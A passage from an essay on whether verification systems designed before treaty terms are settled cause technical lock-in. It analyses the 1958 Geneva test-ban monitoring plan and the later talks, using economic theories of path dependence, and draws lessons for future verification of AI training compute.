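# Technical lock-in when verification systems are designed before treaty terms are settled

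## What can be fixed before a treaty is agreed, and when does it count as lock-in?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the member states of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. A state can do some of this alone, with satellites and intelligence services. The rest needs cooperation, in which one side opens records or sites to show that it is keeping the agreement and the other side draws its own conclusions. A verification system consists of the instruments, data channels, inspections and staff used for this work. The treaty terms are separate from that system and set out what the agreement forbids or limits, the unit in which it states the limit, and the rights of inspection it grants.

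States have sometimes designed verification systems before settling the terms of a treaty. In the summer of 1958, a Conference of Experts in Geneva recommended a network of about 170 to 180 control posts, known as the Geneva System, to police a ban on nuclear tests that diplomats had not yet begun to negotiate. Scientists had also been testing ways of exchanging seismic data for some twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which specifies an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. No treaty limits the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models, but researchers are already working on the thresholds and hardware that would be used to enforce one.

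There are good reasons to design the verification system first. Governments often refuse to sign rules they cannot check, so Harack and colleagues argue that better means of checking widen the range of deals open to states. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which they say became possible after new ways of verifying missiles had appeared. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but that five years of serious effort could change this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an initial verification system for AI that is admittedly incomplete, with legal powers that would let states close its gaps quickly once they want to. The opposing worry, which is hard to prove, is that whoever designs the system first has to guess at the treaty's terms, and that guess may be hard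 to change later.

### Yield, magnitude and compute

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, usually given in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Outsiders cannot measure the yield of an underground test directly, so analysts calculate a seismic magnitude from seismometer records and use it to estimate the yield. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which each full step means ten times the ground motion. A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of roughly 4 in hard rock and less in loose, dry ground. Magnitude is therefore a proxy for yield, which is what the parties care about, and the conversion between the two depends on geology.

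A network detects an event when enough stations register it above the background noise, and its detection threshold is the smallest event it can reliably register. Identifying the event as an explosion or an earthquake usually takes a stronger signal, so stations record some events that analysts cannot identify. On-site inspection was the proposed remedy for these cases.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither was derived by seismologists. Inspections also gave the visiting side a chance to spy. The two governments disagreed over procedures and treaty language too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

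For AI, the quantity under discussion is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. For the common kind of language model, a rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute doesn't include running the finished model to get answers, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from this model would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so thirty billion such answers would use as much compute as the training did.

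A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. An outside inspector would probably have to estimate a model's training compute from the hardware. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, busy 40 percent of the time for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is itself a proxy for what a model can do, which is what governments worry about.

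### What an early design settles

Daley illustrates the problem with a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and request access when the evidence suggested a breach. An engineer could build very little of this without at least provisionally deciding things the treaty is supposed to decide.

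The choice of what quantity to measure has the widest consequences. Revising a numerical threshold later is easier, at least technically. Baker notes that a compute threshold should ideally change over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same risky capabilities with less compute. Replacing compute with another quantity would be much harder. The parties would have to renegotiate which activities fall above the threshold, old measurements would lose much of their value for comparison, and existing sensors might not detect the new quantity at all.

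The choice of sensors limits which treaty terms anybody can check. A seismometer, for example, registers ground motion but cannot detect the radioactive gas that may leak from a test. Replacing an instrument costs money, particularly if it sits at the bottom of a borehole or on the seabed. Adversaries also have to rebuild trust, because each side must check again that the new device measures what it should and nothing more. Replacement is harder still on an AI chip, where a function that the manufacturer has built into the silicon stays until the owner scraps the chip. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put a secure, reprogrammable unit beside the chip so that it could enforce rules agreed later.

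The number of sensors and their sites can also be fixed before a treaty is agreed. Stations placed closer together detect smaller events, so the size of the network largely determines the detection threshold, which affects how small an explosion a treaty can credibly forbid. Adding a station later takes money, a quiet site and the host government's permission. Moving one can upset a balance that the host governments negotiated.

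Changing a data format is trivial at any single station, but every station, data center and national laboratory that exchanges data has to change at about the same time, and someone has to convert the archive. For AI, the equivalents are the format of the usage log and the cryptographic method used to authenticate it.

Writing any of these into legal text can make changing it a diplomatic question, even if the change is technically simple. A technical committee could revise a specification in an operating manual at an ordinary meeting. If negotiators copy the same specification into the treaty, changing it may require an amendment, which needs the consent of the parties and, for some of them, a vote in the legislature.

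Finally, the institution that runs the system has a mandate, a budget, and staff whose skills match the existing methods, all of which favor doing more of the same. But Baker gives evidence that an institution's persistence can also help the parties. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems succeeded a weaker one. International inspection of civil nuclear sites grew from research reactors to all the nuclear facilities in a state, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. However, Baker also reports that a safeguards system whose designers had concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. We therefore learn little from the persistence of an early design until we know what it kept the parties from doing.

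### The economics of lock-in

Economists have argued since the 1980s about what counts as lock-in, mostly in markets. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled people choosing in turn between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reprint the payoffs from his example, and a few columns show the mechanism.

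| Previous adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first person to choose compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and takes A. After ten people have done so, A's payoff is 11 and B's is still 4, because B improves only when people adopt it. Everyone who follows therefore chooses A too. After a hundred adoptions, A's payoff is 20 and B's is still 4, although a hundred adoptions of B would have raised its payoff to 34. A subsidy of just over 6 would have persuaded the first person to choose B, but after a hundred adoptions of A it would take more than 16.

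In that example anyone can predict the winner. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), an earlier version of the argument, adds chance. Two kinds of adopter with opposite tastes arrive in random order. Suppose that half of them start with a payoff of 10 from A and 6 from B, that the other half have the reverse, and that each previous adoption adds 1 to a technology's payoff. Adopters follow their own taste until one technology leads by five adoptions. After that everybody takes the leader, because even people who initially preferred the other technology get a higher payoff from the leader. With these numbers the order of arrival works like a series of coin tosses, and one technology gets its decisive lead after 25 arrivals on average, but nobody can predict which one.

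Verification equipment probably doesn't closely resemble either version. Arthur thought the most common case in practice was that people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, but by the time those conditions change, users and the surrounding machinery have adapted to the technology. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways, both of which were sound engineering choices when they were made.

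The best-known case in this literature is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the QWERTY layout to the inventor Christopher Sholes, who was trying, around 1870, to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs were appearing that did not jam and did not need the layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was standardizing on QWERTY. In the meantime, typing teachers had developed touch typing on QWERTY machines.

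David names three features that then held the layout in place. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that a machine is worth more to an employer if typists know its keyboard, and a typist's training is worth more if offices own the matching machine. The second is economies of scale, since the whole arrangement gets cheaper per user as it spreads. The third is the quasi-irreversibility of investment, meaning that typists could not cheaply unlearn what they had learned. Machines were becoming cheaper to convert in those years while typists were becoming more expensive to retrain, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. In a verification system, too, the equipment may turn out to be cheaper to change than the training, procedures and legal text around it.

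David also made the stronger claim that the industry had standardized on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak and a colleague in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that a Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak had supervised the Navy study, that it was rigged in favor of his layout, and that other studies showed little or no advantage. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, later concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to the needs of their users. These findings seriously weaken the keyboard as an example of harm. They matter less for David's account of why a layout is costly to change, which would hold even if no better layout existed.

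### When persistence is a failure

Liebowitz and Margolis had a more general objection that applies directly to treaties. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of path dependence and accepts only the third as a failure. If an organization buys a type of sensor and keeps it for thirty years, the path dependence is first-degree when the sensor remains good value throughout, so that keeping it does no harm. It is second-degree when a better sensor that nobody could have foreseen appears after ten years; the members may regret the purchase, but they made no mistake. It is third-degree when the better sensor was available at an acceptable price from the beginning and somebody knew it, but the members bought the worse one anyway. To count as a failure, the error must also be remediable, meaning that a feasible arrangement for recognizing and reaching the better outcome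 exists, or existed at the time of the choice, once all the costs of making that arrangement are included.

They doubt that markets produce many errors of this kind. In Arthur's example, adopters who expect a hundred others to follow can see that B will pay more, so they choose it. If they cannot see this, B's owner has a reason to pay early adopters to join, because there is more to gain from B in the long run. An error lasts, they argue, only if somebody knows that B is better and still fails to profit from it. They also point to home video, where Sony's Betamax had almost two years in the American market before RCA's first VHS recorders arrived. VHS machines recorded for longer, and within months they were outselling Betamax despite its early lead.

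Liebowitz and Margolis limit their claim to markets. They are less confident about law, where new rules grow out of old ones and no entrepreneur can get rich by selling a better rule. Treaties seem to fall between the two, and timing matters. Before signature there are often only a few delegations, which can talk to each other and trade concessions, much as the owner of B can offer discounts. Arthur's adopters are trapped because they can't coordinate, but that is a weak explanation for lock-in among three governments that are already negotiating. After signature, change is much harder. It may need the consent of every party, including any that has come to like the old arrangement, and there is no market pressure on a party that refuses. So if lock-in does occur in treaties, we should expect consent rules and sunk investment to explain more of it than the increasing returns in Arthur's model.

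The requirement that somebody knew better raises a difficulty for designers who work ahead of a treaty. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called it the dilemma of control. People cannot predict a technology's social effects early in its life, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (Collingridge, quoted by the writer Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is apparent, society has built itself around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could correct later at tolerable cost, rather than rely on better forecasting.

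A verification system designed before the terms falls on the early side of this dilemma. Nobody could have identified most of its mistakes at the time, so Liebowitz and Margolis would excuse them, but the parties will still bear the consequences. Designers can respond by planning for bad cases. Harack and colleagues, for instance, assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve fast enough to make a given amount of compute far more powerful. A scheme that works under those assumptions should need less correction if they come true. However, it may cost more than a narrower scheme, and it offers no protection against changes the designers did not foresee.

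### Three conditions for lock-in

Lock-in, as the term applies to treaties here, means that an earlier technical choice keeps the parties from terms or methods they would now prefer, because changing it costs too much or needs consent they cannot get. For a historical case to qualify, three things have to be true:

1. A better term or method was available.
2. The parties wanted it.
3. They gave it up because of the earlier technical choice.

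A better method counts as available only if parties starting afresh could have had it at a price they would accept. A network of ten thousand seismic stations would detect smaller explosions than one of three hundred, but if no group of governments would ever have paid for it, they lost nothing by not having it. The price should exclude the cost of undoing the earlier choice, because including it would make the alternative look unaffordable in exactly the cases where lock-in is strongest. That cost belongs under the third condition, as a possible reason why the parties went without the better method.

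The negotiating record should be used to establish what the parties wanted, but this is more complicated when they disagree. Suppose most members of a treaty want a new type of sensor and one government blocks it. If that government would have objected to the sensor in any negotiation, the obstacle is an ordinary disagreement. If it would have accepted the sensor at the outset, and refuses now only because the old design suits it and the rules let it keep that design, the earlier choice has given it a veto that it would not otherwise have used. Only the second case properly meets the condition, and it is harder to document because it depends on what a government would have done.

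I expect most candidate cases of lock-in to fail the causal condition. Negotiators may have kept an early design on its merits, so a later treaty's resemblance to it is not enough to show lock-in. Better evidence would be a proposal that negotiators dropped, citing the cost of conversion, or a change that went through quickly once somebody had removed the technical obstacle.

A choice that meets all three conditions may still have been the right one given what was known at the time, so meeting them does not mean the designers were to blame. The conditions test only whether designing early had a downside. Liebowitz and Margolis also ask whether anyone could have known better, which helps determine whether more careful designers could have avoided that downside.

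Obsolescence, disuse and limits of scientific knowledge can all look like lock-in. Equipment becomes obsolete when better technology overtakes it or when the activity it was meant to monitor changes. Parties that can replace it and do so were never locked in, but they are locked in if they want to replace it and the old design prevents them. Disuse occurs when states never build a system, or build it but never bring the treaty into force. The cause usually lies outside the equipment, which may work well. Scientific limits can also restrict which treaties are possible. In 1963, seismology could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, which narrowed the treaties on offer. Calling that limit lock-in would require showing that an earlier design decision had made it worse.

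The hardest case to distinguish is a political preference presented as a technical objection. A government that does not want a ban has a strong incentive to call the monitoring inadequate, since that sounds better than saying it wants to go on testing. Its response to improved monitoring is a useful check. If the objection was technical, the government should reduce its demands, but if it was cover, the government will tend to find another objection. The check is imperfect because better instruments sometimes reveal new ways to cheat, which can lead a government to raise its demands in good faith.

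## Did the monitoring plan of 1958 constrain the first test-ban talks?

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether a test ban or its monitoring should come first. Soviet leaders wanted to ban tests at once and set up controls later, since they regarded inspectors as potential spies. American leaders wanted controls before they signed anything, since a closed society might test in secret. In April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts and told Khrushchev that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the two governments understood this differently. Soviet officials thought the experts would work out formalities for a treaty already on its way, while American officials thought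 they would find out whether a treaty was possible.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that he did not expect the scientists to need political guidance. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), the American scientists therefore had to decide how many monitoring posts a ban needed without knowing how much risk of undetected cheating their government would accept.

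### How the experts arrived at 170 posts

Sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions in the air, and underwater sound would reveal those at sea. For deep underground explosions, the experts had only seismic waves to rely on, and their data came from a single test, Rainier. The United States had set off this 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957, and it was the first to keep all its radioactivity underground. Jacobson and Stein note that the experts declined to recommend anything for explosions at very high altitude, for which they had no test to work from.

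The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first motion of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so its first wave should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake's first wave lifts the ground at some stations and lowers it at others, so one clear downward reading shows that the event was an earthquake. Upward readings alone are much weaker evidence of an explosion, because there may have been no station where the ground dropped. The experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations, which largely determined the size of the network.

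The delegations discussed three networks.

| Plan | Control posts | Basis for the number | Estimated capability underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Range at which posts can hear tests in the atmosphere | Identifies 5% of events at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 and 90% at 20 (a Western estimate) |
| American | About 650 | First motion at five stations | Identifies 90% of events at 1 kiloton and above |
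| British | 160 to 170 on land, plus 10 ships | First motion at five stations | Identifies 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, and few at 1 kiloton |

Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, wanted to supplement his proposed monitoring network with existing earthquake observatories. Western scientists objected that an operator could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires on a seismograph. Two young physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, produced the American figure for the number of monitoring posts, and Fedorov made clear that Moscow would not accept so many. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then used the American method but raised the minimum yield at which the network had to work from 1 kiloton to 5, which cut the number of posts by about three-quarters.

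The Soviet scientists calculated that a network able to detect 5-kiloton tests would need 130 posts, but they accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference ended. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville calls this a major political concession because it would have put 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with 30 or more people. He also reports that the Soviet side had pressed throughout for a network that worked down to 1 kiloton, which would have made little sense if they were planning to cheat.

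Even Penney's network would leave some 20 to 100 events a year of 5 kilotons or more that nobody could distinguish from a test without visiting the site. The experts agreed that an international body could send inspectors, but they didn't settle who would decide when to send them. Western governments wanted inspections to follow automatically from the readings, while the Soviet government wanted a separate decision on each case, with a veto for itself.

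The form of the final report also mattered. James Fisk, the American chairman, suggested describing all three networks and their capabilities and limitations. Fedorov would agree only to a report that recommended one. Fisk asked Washington whether Penney's network carried an acceptable risk, could not get an assurance, and agreed to it anyway. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty with a control system based on the experts' report, and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. Jacobson and Stein write that the figure of 170 to 180 posts was "the fixed basis for negotiations" for the next three years.

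### New data and a new way to cheat

In the weeks before the treaty talks opened on October 31, 1958, the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series in Nevada. Two of the underground explosions, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave good seismic records, but the signals were only about 60 percent as strong as the Rainier data had led seismologists to expect. American seismologists also concluded that the first motion had to be three times as large as the background noise before anyone could read its direction reliably. The experts had assumed that twice as large would be enough.

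By a rough calculation, a network designed to identify events at 5 kilotons would really do so at about 20. A signal that is 60 percent as strong as expected, and has to be 1.5 times as strong as planned, falls short by a factor of 2.5. American seismologists in this period apparently used a formula in which ground motion grows with the two-thirds power of yield. By that formula, a test would have to be about four times larger (2.5 to the power 1.5) to make up the shortfall.

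American officials had arrived at the same figure by the end of the year. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, dated December 30, 1958, lists the responses they considered. They could put 100 seismographs at each post instead of 10, add unmanned stations between the posts, or carry out more inspections. They could also permit underground tests below some yield, or ban only atmospheric tests, as the Atomic Energy Commission preferred. Eisenhower's science advisers saw an advantage in making better use of inspections, because it would leave the experts' conclusions alone. Four months after the experts signed it, the 1958 report was already making some responses more attractive than others.

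James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, presented the data on January 5, 1959, without proposing what to do about it. Jacobson and Stein think he made no proposal partly because Washington's agencies could not have agreed on a reasonable one. Tsarapkin, now the chief Soviet negotiator, refused to discuss the data. He argued that political negotiations needed a fixed basis and that the treaty's control organization could deal with new data once the organization existed. He also accused the Americans of wanting ten times as many inspections as the experts had contemplated. Wadsworth later wrote that the new data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

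Meanwhile Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a test ban, had asked colleagues to look for ways of evading the network. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found one. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back instead of being crushed, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter thought this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, had told the experts in 1958 that decoupling would not work, and now had to admit his calculations had been wrong.

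A panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner reviewed both problems for the White House and reported in March 1959. It thought decoupling would probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold. It also concluded that 100 seismometers at each post would make first motion much easier to read, and that unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake zones could identify 98 percent of events at 1 kiloton. The Hardtack problem therefore had proposed technical fixes within months, but decoupling worried most of the American scientists more because they saw no effective remedy. A suitable cavity later proved hard to build, though. In 1962 American engineers planned one for an explosion of only 100 tons and expected it to cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction.

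### The dispute over seismometers

Soviet diplomats held out until November 1959, when the three governments sent scientists back to Geneva as Technical Working Group II. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth uses the verbatim records to show that Fedorov treated the 1958 report as a binding legal document. The report specified what seismometers the control posts should have, but the Americans had recorded Hardtack II on a somewhat different type, the Benioff seismograph. Fedorov's team argued that the readings were therefore irrelevant to the agreed network. Fisk replied that no existing seismometer, Soviet or American, met the specification.

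In the second week, the delegations discovered that the Russian and English texts of the specification differed. The Americans quickly built an instrument that followed the Soviet interpretation, and on December 9 they installed it in Oklahoma next to one similar to those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument based on the Soviet interpretation was clearly worse at showing first motion. The Soviet scientists still maintained their objection.

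The Soviet scientists also had objections that did not depend on the instruments. Seismic waves arrive weakly at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers from an explosion. The Soviet scientists left out readings from this zone, which raised the average magnitude for each test, while the Americans included them. From much the same tests, the Americans fitted the formula M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet side fitted M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y, where M is magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The two formulas differ by only about 0.1 of a magnitude at 19 kilotons, but at 1 kiloton the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2.

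Small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, so a modest difference in magnitude greatly changes the number of events a network has to sort through. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000 and the Soviet scientists at 3,000.

Barth found that the scientists divided entirely along national lines, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. Jacobson and Stein infer that the Soviet team had instructions not to accept anything that made the 1958 network look less effective. A delegation with such instructions would have challenged the data no matter what the report specified. It could also cite the clause on seismometers, which was probably a better argument than it would otherwise have had.

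Decoupling came up in the same meetings. The Soviet scientists first tried to refute the theory, then admitted that it was valid on paper but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. The group finished on December 18 without a joint assessment, but it agreed on a list of improvements to the network's equipment and techniques. Neither delegation regarded these improvements as a breach of the 1958 report.

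### The proposed limit of magnitude 4.75

On February 11, 1960, the United States proposed a treaty that would ban underground tests only above a certain size. It set the limit as a seismic magnitude of 4.75 instead of a yield, and officials in Washington believed this corresponded to 19 or 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of a fraction of the suspicious events, which the Americans estimated would mean about twenty visits a year in the Soviet Union.

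Their conversion came from Nevada data and the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y. Setting m to 4.75 gives log Y = (4.75 − 3.9) / (2/3) = 1.275, so Y is about 19. Richards and Zavales compare this formula with two that seismologists published decades later, when they had data from many more explosions.

| Formula | What it describes | log Y at magnitude 4.75 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | American assumption in 1960 | 1.275 | About 19 kilotons |
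| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, in wet volcanic rock (published 1981) | 1.025 | About 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Balapan, part of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan (published 1992) | 0.4 | About 2.5 kilotons |

The same limit would therefore have let the United States test at about four times the yield the Soviet Union could test at its main site. To allow 10 kilotons at Balapan, the treaty would have needed a magnitude limit there of about 5.2. The difference arises because the rock around an explosion affects how much energy goes into seismic waves, and the rock further away affects how much of that energy the waves lose before they reach a station.

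The choice of ground also matters within one country. American scientists later found that a test in loose alluvium, a deposit of sand and gravel, gave a signal one-seventh as large as the same test in volcanic rock. A country could have tested in alluvium to keep a bigger explosion under the limit, although the ground above would probably have collapsed and left a visible hole.

Tsarapkin at first objected that magnitude was a controversial unit, as the working group had just shown. The formula that the American delegation defended in December converts magnitude 4.75 into about 13 kilotons, while the Soviet formula gives about 7, though the delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. In March the Soviet government accepted the figure anyway, on condition that nobody carried out smaller underground tests either while the three countries did joint research.

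At that time the Soviet Union had never set off a nuclear explosion underground, so it had no measurements from its own site. In March 1960 Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported a signal like that of a 5-kiloton explosion under Rainier conditions, but Albert Latter said he did not accept the claim without more details. The first Soviet underground nuclear test, in October 1961, had a magnitude of about 4.8, just over the proposed limit. In December 1961 the Americans' own Gnome test, 3 kilotons in New Mexico salt, gave stronger signals than their 5-kiloton Logan test had.

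In August 1961 the United States offered to drop the magnitude limit in return for more posts or inspections. The following spring it dropped the limit outright, partly because magnitude was so hard to determine. If the parties had signed a treaty with a 4.75 limit in 1960, correcting the imbalance might have required the consent of the side that benefited. The problem would have stayed hidden while the ban on smaller tests lasted, and the Soviet Union would have discovered it when it resumed those tests.

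### Inspection quotas and the partial ban

By the spring of 1960, two questions remained for the heads of government to settle at a summit in Paris. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) identifies these as the number of inspections in each country and the length of the ban on small tests. On May 1, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of agreement at the summit disappeared. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

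Dropping the 1958 design did not end the deadlock. The Western draft treaty of April 1961 had incorporated the network by reference to the reports of the Conference of Experts and the later working groups. Changing those specifications would have required the consent of all the nuclear powers, so these provisions could have produced lock-in after signature.

A Western draft of August 1962 dropped the old design. It relied mostly on stations that each country would staff itself, under international observers, and let a commission set technical standards by majority vote. A British minister said that "only a handful" of new stations would be needed on Soviet territory; Western governments had previously wanted 19. The Soviet government rejected the draft because it still required on-site inspections.

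American research had made this change possible. After the Berkner panel's report, the Defense Department started a large seismology program called Vela. By 1962 it had reduced the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. The United States also lowered its demand for inspections from about twenty a year to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet government had proposed three in 1961, then none, and then two or three. In his memoirs Khrushchev explained that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

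A compromise on the number of inspections might not have been enough to secure a comprehensive ban. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the country needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead, an objection that no monitoring network could resolve. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban even if the two governments had agreed on inspections.

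In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and dropped his demand to suspend underground tests at the same time. The three governments finished the text within weeks and signed it on August 5. The treaty has five short articles and sets up no verification system, so each party monitors the others with its own instruments. Over the next thirty years the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

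### Was the Geneva System a case of lock-in?

The 1958 design counts as lock-in only if it made the parties give up a better term or method that was available and that they wanted. The events of 1959 provide some evidence that it did. Soviet diplomats cited the agreed report when they refused for ten months to discuss new data, and Soviet scientists then used the report's instrument specification to reject that data. Fisk had suggested a report with three networks, which might have avoided some of the trouble. New measurements would then have changed the estimated capability of each option instead of undermining the only plan that both sides had endorsed. Jacobson and Stein criticize the American government for proposing the conference without working out what it would do if the experts agreed.

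But it is hard to identify a treaty term that the parties lost because of the design. The most obvious candidates are a larger network or more inspections to make up for the weaker signals. Fedorov had ruled out 650 posts in the summer of 1958, before anything was fixed, so an earlier commitment does not explain why the Soviet government refused them later. More sensitive equipment at the existing posts was less contentious. The scientists agreed on improvements in December 1959, and in March the diplomats had already accepted an article that required a review of the network two years after the treaty took effect and allowed annual reviews after that.

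A partial ban was also possible and could have been monitored without the Geneva System. Senator Albert Gore suggested one in November 1958 and Eisenhower proposed a version in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it because American underground tests would continue. The Geneva System's design may have delayed the partial ban slightly by keeping both governments focused on a comprehensive one. Jacobson and Stein describe American policy in these years as almost impossible to redirect once the talks had begun, though they attribute this mostly to the need for consensus among divided agencies.

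The comprehensive ban seems to have failed over inspections. If the design had been the main obstacle, the talks should have moved forward after the Western governments abandoned it in 1962, but the same disagreement continued. The United States asked for fewer inspections as monitoring improved, which suggests that at least part of its concern was technical. The number the Soviet Union would accept did not follow the seismology in either direction, and Khrushchev's explanation for it was political. On this evidence, the design made the talks slower and more bitter, but it does not meet the third condition for lock-in.

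Later research makes the American decision to move away from the 1958 network look worse. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network would have monitored tests worldwide down to about magnitude 3, while the United States had said it wanted about magnitude 4, a tenfold difference. If the later Nevada formula holds for such small explosions, magnitude 3 corresponds to a yield of about 70 tons. In 1994 seismologists predicted that a much sparser network of about 50 stations would reach magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America.

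The estimate of unidentifiable earthquakes was even further off. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China alone would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Romney had estimated 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide at magnitude 4 and above, while the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also underestimated the network's ability to detect small events, and his formula gave too high a yield for a given magnitude.

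First motion, the method that had determined the size of the network, proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the start of the signal. Comparing waves that travel along the earth's surface with waves that travel through its interior did work, because earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions with equally strong interior waves. Seismologists were only beginning to establish this in 1963, too late for the negotiators to use it. With that method and simple checks on depth and location, they could later identify essentially all events down to magnitude 4.5, which would have been enough to police the limit proposed in 1960.

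Good identification methods were therefore scarce in 1958 because scientific knowledge was limited, not because of the experts' design. If anything, the error was the opposite of lock-in. The United States came to regard the agreed network as inadequate because of estimates that were too pessimistic, when keeping the early design would have given it better monitoring than it was asking for.

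## How much of the 1996 test-ban network was settled before the negotiations?

After 1963, underground tests remained legal, and supporters of a complete ban had to show that outsiders could detect them. Seismologists discussed the problem from time to time in Geneva, at what later became the Conference on Disarmament, the main multilateral body for negotiating arms control. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that after one such meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional talks would produce nothing concrete. Sweden proposed a standing group, and in July 1976 the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). It met until August 1996, a few weeks before the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

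Johnson writes in *Unfinished Business* (2009) that non-nuclear and non-aligned governments had pressed for the group, partly to answer claims that nobody could verify an underground ban. Its mandate covered only seismic monitoring. The experts had to specify a network of stations, a way to send the data, and centers to process it, but they had no say over what a treaty should forbid. They worked by consensus, so American and Soviet experts both had to agree on every design.

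### Three designs in twenty years

The group completed its first design in March 1978. Staff at more than fifty observatories would reduce each signal to a few numbers, such as its arrival time, amplitude and dominant frequency. They would send these "Level I" data over the weather services' network, and international centers would combine them to locate events. Stations would send "Level II" data, the full recording of the ground's motion, or waveform, only on request.

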